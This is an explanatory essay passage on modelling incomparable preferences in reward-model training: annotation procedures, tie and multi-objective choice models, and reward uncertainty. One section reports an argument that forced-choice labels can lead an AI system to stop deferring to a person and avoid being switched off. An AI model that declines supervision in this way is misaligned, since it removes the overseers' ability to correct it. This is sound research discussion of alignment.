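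Developers have several ways to learn which labels depend on the procedure. For Marta's 100 pairs, they would require the following extra work.

| Remedy | Extra work | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| "Not sure" answer | None | Which pairs she says she is unsure about |
| Graded answers | Very little | How strong she says each preference is |
| Repeating 20 pairs under X | 20 labels | How much her answers vary under one procedure |
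| Rating the answers in 20 pairs separately | 40 ratings | Whether a second procedure changes her answers |

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for letting annotators say that they can't choose. They prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable answers will look irrational to the system learning from them, because they may choose differently next time. A "not sure" option avoids this, but annotators who earn a fixed sum per pair could use it to skip difficult comparisons. It also discards any slight leaning. Asking unsure annotators which answer they lean towards would recover that information and would take one extra click per unsure pair. "About the same" can't replace "not sure", because it doesn't separate indifference from imprecision.

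Grades such as "slightly better" take almost no effort to collect, and they still record which answer the annotator preferred in every comparison. But an annotator can be certain that one answer is slightly better, so a developer who treats "slightly" as "unsure" will discard some reliable labels. It is also safer to compare grades given by one person than grades from different people or companies.

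Repeating questions is the usual way to check annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of estimating how careful an annotator is: having them label some pairs twice, and having an expert check their work. Repeated labels often gave the better estimate, especially when opinion on the pairs was evenly divided, because a careful annotator may still disagree with the expert. But using repeated labels this way assumes that careful annotators nearly always repeat their labels, and Marta, who is careful, contradicts herself on 12.8% of pairs. If her pay depended on consistency, she could always pick the longer answer when unsure, which would make her labels more consistent but no more informative.

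Only a second procedure would reveal that Marta's labels depend on how the developer asks. Using one takes the most work per pair, but the developer needs to do it only for a sample of pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 87.2% and 72.8% agreement, a developer would need to repeat about 120 pairs under X and another 120 under Y. That is a lot for one annotator, but many annotators could share the work, as long as each repeats their own pairs. The 240 pairs would be less than 1% of a dataset the size of Wang and colleagues'.

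A developer would probably learn the most from a given budget by offering "not sure" with a follow-up question on every pair and using a second procedure on a small sample. The developer could then check whether the labels that change between procedures are mostly those marked "not sure". If so, those labels deserve less weight in training. If unsure annotators lean the same way under both procedures, dropping their labels would discard information about how close the answers are.

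## How can ranking and reward models represent incomparable options?

Even if annotators can report that two answers are incomparable, most reward models can't represent this. They give each answer a single number, and for any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger. Researchers have proposed several richer models, but some of these can't represent incomparable options either.

### One number for each answer

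The choice model behind most reward models is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, and d = r(A) − r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)).

A developer fits the model by finding the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. The formula gives 50% only when d is zero, so under this model an even split always implies that the two answers are equally good. That inference is correct if the person choosing is indifferent but wrong if they are undecided.

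Suppose Marta compares each pair of three answers many times. A+ is a slightly improved version of A, and she picks it over A 90% of the time. She can't rank either of them against a very different answer, B, so she picks B half the time in both comparisons. If A and B have equal rewards, A+ should also beat B 90% of the time, so no three rewards fit all of her choices. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit gives A+ a 76% chance of beating A, A+ a 64% chance of beating B, and B a 64% chance of beating A. The model therefore understates her preference for A+ over A and predicts preferences for A+ over B and for B over A that she doesn't have.

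Some developers let people answer "equal" but keep the same formula, counting each "equal" as half a win for each option. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses this method to rate language models from about 1.8 million comparisons, and counts "both are bad" votes the same way. Ratings based only on decisive votes correlated at 0.999 with the main ratings, so the half-wins hardly affect a ranking of language models. They could matter more to a reward model, which scores individual answers that people may have compared only once.

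*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions whether a draw means that two language models are equally strong. Draws made up 30% to 40% of the votes in three datasets, and ignoring them when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1% to 3%. Draws were more common for very easy or highly objective questions. Both answers to such questions may be correct, so many of these draws probably reflect indifference rather than incomparability.

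### Adding ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties long before anyone trained language models. In 1967, Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge may be unable to detect a small difference, and so declares a tie unless the difference passes a threshold. Their formula is

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + ν e^(−d)),

where a larger ν means a wider threshold. The probability that B wins has the same form with the sign of d reversed, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. In 1970, Davidson proposed a model in which the odds of A winning, B winning and a tie are

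e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : 2ν.

Allowing ties in Davidson's model doesn't change the odds of A winning against B winning, whereas in Rao and Kupper's model it does.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both models into DPO. They assumed that equally good answers tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. The chance of a tie then falls as follows.

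| Difference in reward | Rao and Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |

In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the difference in reward and is highest when that difference is zero. Training on a tie therefore pushes the two rewards together. Chen and colleagues found that training on tied pairs made translations and summaries worse with ordinary DPO, but not with their versions of it. But for translation, their tied pairs were those with the closest automatic quality scores. The result is good evidence about answers of nearly equal quality, but it doesn't show what would happen with incomparable answers.

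If an annotator reports a tie because two answers are incomparable, training the reward model to give them similar scores is a mistake. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a model for graded labels in which the middle grade covers both pairs of answers that are "approximately equal" and pairs the annotator is unsure how to rank.

A tie model can come close to Marta's three comparisons if its threshold is wide enough, by placing B about halfway between A and A+. It fails with a fourth answer. Let B+ be a slightly improved version of B, and suppose Marta picks each improved answer over its original 90% of the time but can't rank either version of A against either version of B. For any four rewards,

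[r(A+) − r(B)] + [r(B+) − r(A)] = [r(A+) − r(A)] + [r(B+) − r(B)].

Both differences on the right are large enough to produce a win 90% of the time. At least one difference on the left must therefore be as large, so the model predicts that A+ beats B, or that B+ beats A, at least 90% of the time. The same is true of any model that gives each option a single score and in which the chance of winning rises with the difference between scores.

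### Ranges of values

Another approach is to give each option a range of values instead of a single value. In an interval order, A ranks above B only if A's lowest value exceeds B's highest:

L(A) > U(B).

Two options are unranked if their ranges overlap. Benavoli and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which each option has one value and a person can rank two options only if their values differ by more than a fixed amount. They attribute the failure to rank closer options to a limited ability to tell them apart, not to a conflict between values.

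An interval order can leave out preferences that people are sure of, even though it seems a natural way to represent an imprecision range. Marta's range for her gamble runs from £20 to £28. If a researcher adds £1 to whatever the gamble pays, her range might run from £21 to £29. The two ranges overlap, so an interval order leaves the gambles unranked, although she is certain she would rather have the extra pound.

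Choosing different ranges can solve the problem for A, A+ and B, but not once B+ is included. If A+ ranks above A, and B+ ranks above B, then U(A) < L(A+) and U(B) < L(B+). If A+ and B are unranked, L(A+) can't be higher than U(B). Putting these together gives

U(A) < L(A+) ≤ U(B) < L(B+),

so B+ must rank above A, although Marta can't rank those two.

### Several values for each option

The difficulty disappears if each option has a list of values, or vector, and A ranks above B only when A is better on every component. Suppose the answers have these scores for clarity and completeness: A = (4, 7), A+ = (4.2, 7.2) and B = (6, 5). The table compares the vector ranking with an interval order in which each answer's range runs from its lowest score to its highest.

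| Pair | Interval order | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | Unranked, because 4.2–7.2 overlaps 4–7 | A+ ranks above A |
| A and B | Unranked, because 4–7 overlaps 5–6 | Unranked |
| A+ and B | Unranked, because 4.2–7.2 overlaps 5–6 | Unranked |

The vectors match Marta's preferences because clarity is compared with clarity and completeness with completeness. B+ = (6.2, 5.2) also fits her preferences, since it ranks above B but neither above nor below A or A+.

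However, this rule can leave too much unranked. An answer that scores (20, 6.9) is far clearer than A and only slightly less complete, but the rule doesn't rank it above A. People's imprecision ranges, in contrast, end once one option improves enough for them to be sure which they prefer.

One solution is to make each component an overall judgement. For example, one component could weight clarity at 60% and the other at 40%. A then becomes (5.2, 5.8) and B becomes (5.6, 5.4), so A and B are still unranked. The much clearer answer becomes about (14.8, 12.1) and ranks above both. This is close to keeping a set of utilities for a person, as described earlier.

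Cailloux and Destercke describe a different solution, in which an option must be at least as good as another on most criteria, and not much worse on any, to rank above it. In their example, (1, 1, 0) is better than (0, 0, 2) on two of the three criteria but two points worse on the third, which is enough for a veto, so the options are unranked. This rule tolerates small losses, but somebody has to decide how large a loss justifies a veto.

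With more than two options, the developer also has to decide which ones are acceptable. Suppose Marta can choose from A, B and C, where C = (4.5, 5.5). C is clearer than A and more complete than B, so neither ranks above it, and a rule that removes only dominated options (worse than another option on every component) keeps all three. But C isn't the best on either component, so it is excluded by a rule that requires an option to be best by at least one standard, as in Levi's theory. Benavoli and colleagues present both rules as possible models of choice.

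A model can learn such vectors from people's choices if they can select more than one option. In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues used 100 choices to recover two hidden utilities, up to changes of scale that would not affect the choices. A model that gives each option a single number can't represent incomparability, even if it learns from incomplete rankings. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) accepts partial rankings as feedback but fits one reward function to them, so it also ranks the options that people left unranked.

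### A label for incomparable options

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, go further and make incomparability one of the possible labels. A person compares two sequences of actions, such as two car journeys, and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues assume that people answer "incomparable" when objectives such as speed and safety conflict. They acknowledge that ambiguity or missing information can also prevent people from choosing, but their model doesn't cover these cases.

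They set requirements for the most likely label in extreme cases. It should be a preference for one option when that option is vastly better on every objective, "equivalent" when the options are identical on every objective, and "incomparable" when each option is vastly better on at least one objective.

With two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a loss that is convex in the difference between the options' utilities. The loss measures how badly the model fits a label, and a convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps moving downhill ends at the lowest point. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex. Intuitively, the loss for an "incomparable" label should be low when A is much faster and B much safer, and also when B is much faster and A much safer. Halfway between these cases the two journeys are identical, so the loss should be higher there than in either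 case, which is impossible if the loss is convex.

The model that Drago and colleagues propose gives each label a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. For two objectives, if δ₁ and δ₂ are the amounts by which A is better than B, the scores are

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| A is better | (δ₁ + δ₂) ÷ 2 |
| B is better | −(δ₁ + δ₂) ÷ 2 |
| Equivalent | α |
| Incomparable | γ × \|δ₁ − δ₂\| ÷ √2 + β |

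α and β set how readily the person calls options equivalent or incomparable, and γ sets how strongly they react to conflict. With a single objective and no "incomparable" label, the formula becomes Davidson's model. Removing the "equivalent" label as well gives the Bradley-Terry model.

The model can reproduce Marta's pattern. If we multiply the utilities in the earlier example by ten, so that the small improvement matters, and set α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model labels A+ as better than A with a probability of 73%. When B is compared with either A or A+, the model labels the pair "incomparable" with a probability above 99.9%.

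One weakness is that "incomparable" can score higher than "A is better" even when A is better on both objectives, because its score depends on how much δ₁ and δ₂ differ, not on whether they have opposite signs. For example, if γ were 1 and A were better by 1 on one objective and by 41 on the other, "incomparable" would score 28 and "A is better" would score 21. Keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this for two objectives. With four or more objectives, no value of γ both prevents it and meets the original requirements.

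Drago and colleagues also prove upper limits on the error in predicting such labels, assuming that the number of objectives is known and that utility is a linear function of known features. If the developer finds the best fit, the limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. If the search stops at a local minimum rather than the best fit, the limit has an extra term that depends on how often people answer "incomparable", and collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. For two objectives, they describe a method that finds the best fit and so avoids this term.

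Even perfect data would not fully reveal the objectives. The labels determine the sum of a person's utilities, so a developer can always find the behaviour that is best for the sum. With two objectives, the labels also determine each one separately, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. Any behaviour the developer finds by weighting the two learned objectives is then a compromise that no other behaviour beats on both, but this method may miss some of these compromises. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well, and Drago and colleagues say that their guarantees become vacuous with more than three.

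The mathematics shows what we could learn from the labels if people followed the model, but the grid world that Drago and colleagues use to illustrate their results can't show whether people do. The experiment with squares and rectangles offers some evidence that they do, since students were undecided more often when they had more to weigh. However, an annotator might also answer "incomparable" because a comparison is confusing, and the model would wrongly treat this as a conflict between objectives.

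### Why forced choices look like mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues' proof that forced choices make people look irrational starts from a person who has two utilities and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies a little each time. If t is the average weight on the first utility, τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are A's advantages over B, the probability of choosing A is approximately

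Φ[(tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) ÷ (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z.

Suppose Marta's weight on clarity averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. She is then equally likely to choose A or B. A+'s advantages over B are −1.8 and 2.2, so the formula gives a probability of Φ(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or 69%, that she chooses A+ over B. Yet she always chooses A+ over A, because A+ is better whatever the weight. A system built on the assumption that she has a single utility will count many of her choices as mistakes, although neither choice between A and B is wrong.

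This matters in a model called an assistance game, in which a system tries to do what a person wants. The system can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can accept the proposal or switch the system off. If the person always picks the better option, the system loses nothing by deferring. If the system is certain that it knows the person's utility and believes the person makes mistakes, it does better by never deferring. Benavoli and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 simulations, in which a system that learned only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. They argue that forced choices could therefore lead a system to avoid supervision by someone who is perfectly rational.

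The argument that the system would misjudge Marta is convincing, but the conclusion about supervision applies only to a system with no doubt about her utility. A system that is uncertain enough about a person's utility may still defer to them, even if it considers them error-prone. Allowing people to say that options are incomparable doesn't fully solve the problem either, because in the version of the game with two utilities, a system that is certain of both still has no reason to defer to a person who really does make mistakes.

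A developer could also look for a pattern in Marta's apparent mistakes, which occur when clarity and completeness conflict and disappear when one answer is better on both. With a model that allows some comparisons to be noisier than others, the developer could detect this pattern from repeated labels, even if annotators always had to pick one answer. But the model would not reveal the effect of an elicitation procedure that shifted the average weight she gives each quality.

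### Rewards with a spread

Some recent reward models predict a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends this approach and then converts each distribution into one reward, which is lower when the model is more uncertain. For example, suppose answer A's reward has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while answer B's has an average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the developer subtracts a tenth of the variance, A scores 4.6 and B scores about 4.8, so B ranks first. This may prevent a system from pursuing mistaken rewards, but it doesn't represent incomparability, because the final numbers rank every pair.

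Keeping the distributions doesn't solve the problem if the model treats them as independent. Suppose A's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 7, and A+'s anywhere from 4.2 to 7.2. If the model draws the two rewards independently, A+ gets the higher reward only 56% of the time. If the model instead represents A+'s reward as always 0.2 higher than A's, it ranks A+ first every time.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models with identical configurations gave inconsistent scores, which shows that some of the spread comes from the models rather than the people who supplied the labels. *RewardUQ* (2026) accounts for this by giving each reward an upper and a lower limit, which reflect how little a model can learn from a finite dataset. These limits can be far apart even when every annotator is sure, so a wide gap doesn't necessarily mean that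 the annotators' preferences are imprecise.

Disagreement between people can produce the same spread. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that predicted distributions were more likely to have several peaks when annotators disagreed more. For instance, half of the annotators might rate an answer 3 and the other half 7. But a single annotator who sometimes judges by clarity and sometimes by completeness could also produce peaks at 3 and 7, so the distribution alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

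| Source of the spread | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model's ignorance | Scores change when the developer retrains the model, and the spread shrinks with more data |
| Disagreement between people | People repeat their own labels but differ from one another |
| One person's imprecision | The person reports being unsure, or gives different labels under different procedures |

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the model's uncertainty from variation among annotations and reduces the reward for both. However, that variation combines disagreement between people with each person's own imprecision.

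### Choosing between unranked options

A system that represents options as incomparable still needs a way to handle them. It could ask the person, abstain, keep both options, or use a tie-break.

Asking is most useful when the system is uncertain about a preference that the person really has. Suppose its estimate of the difference in value between two options is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Finding out which is better would improve the outcome by about 0.8 on average, so asking is worthwhile if it loses less value than that. If the person is undecided, asking may gain nothing, and the system might mistake an answer that depends on the wording for a firm preference. Questions also take up people's time. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking carries any penalty, a system that is certain of a person's utility will never ask, even if the person is perfectly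 rational. They conclude that people who want to supervise a system should not penalise it for asking.

Abstaining leaves things as they are, which is sensible if a wrong choice would be hard to undo. But it favours the status quo and can leave a system unable to do much. If the scores on different components are independent, one option is better than the other on every component in half of comparisons when there are two components, but in only 1 of 512 when there are ten.

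Keeping both options leaves the decision to the person, but the number of options kept can grow quickly as scores gain components. Among 100 options with independent scores, on average about 5 are undominated with two components and about 14 with three. During training, a developer can keep both answers by leaving their relative chances unchanged. Chen and colleagues show that DPO should ideally do this when people choose the two answers in a pair equally often. But the language model then keeps whatever preference it had before training, which may be unrelated to what people want.

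A tie-break, such as choosing the shorter answer, takes little computation and always produces a decision, but applying it to one pair at a time can create a cycle. Suppose A is the shortest answer, B is longer and A+ is the longest. A+ ranks above A because it is better on both components, but the tie-break puts A above B and B above A+. The system should therefore remove A, which is dominated, before it applies the tie-break to the other two. It would then choose B. But if it uses the same tie-break thousands of times, it will consistently favour short answers even though people didn't ask for them.

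Choosing at random avoids this bias, but a series of random choices could replace A+ with B and then B with A. The result would be a loss, like Marta's when she bought her gamble for £27 and sold it for £22.
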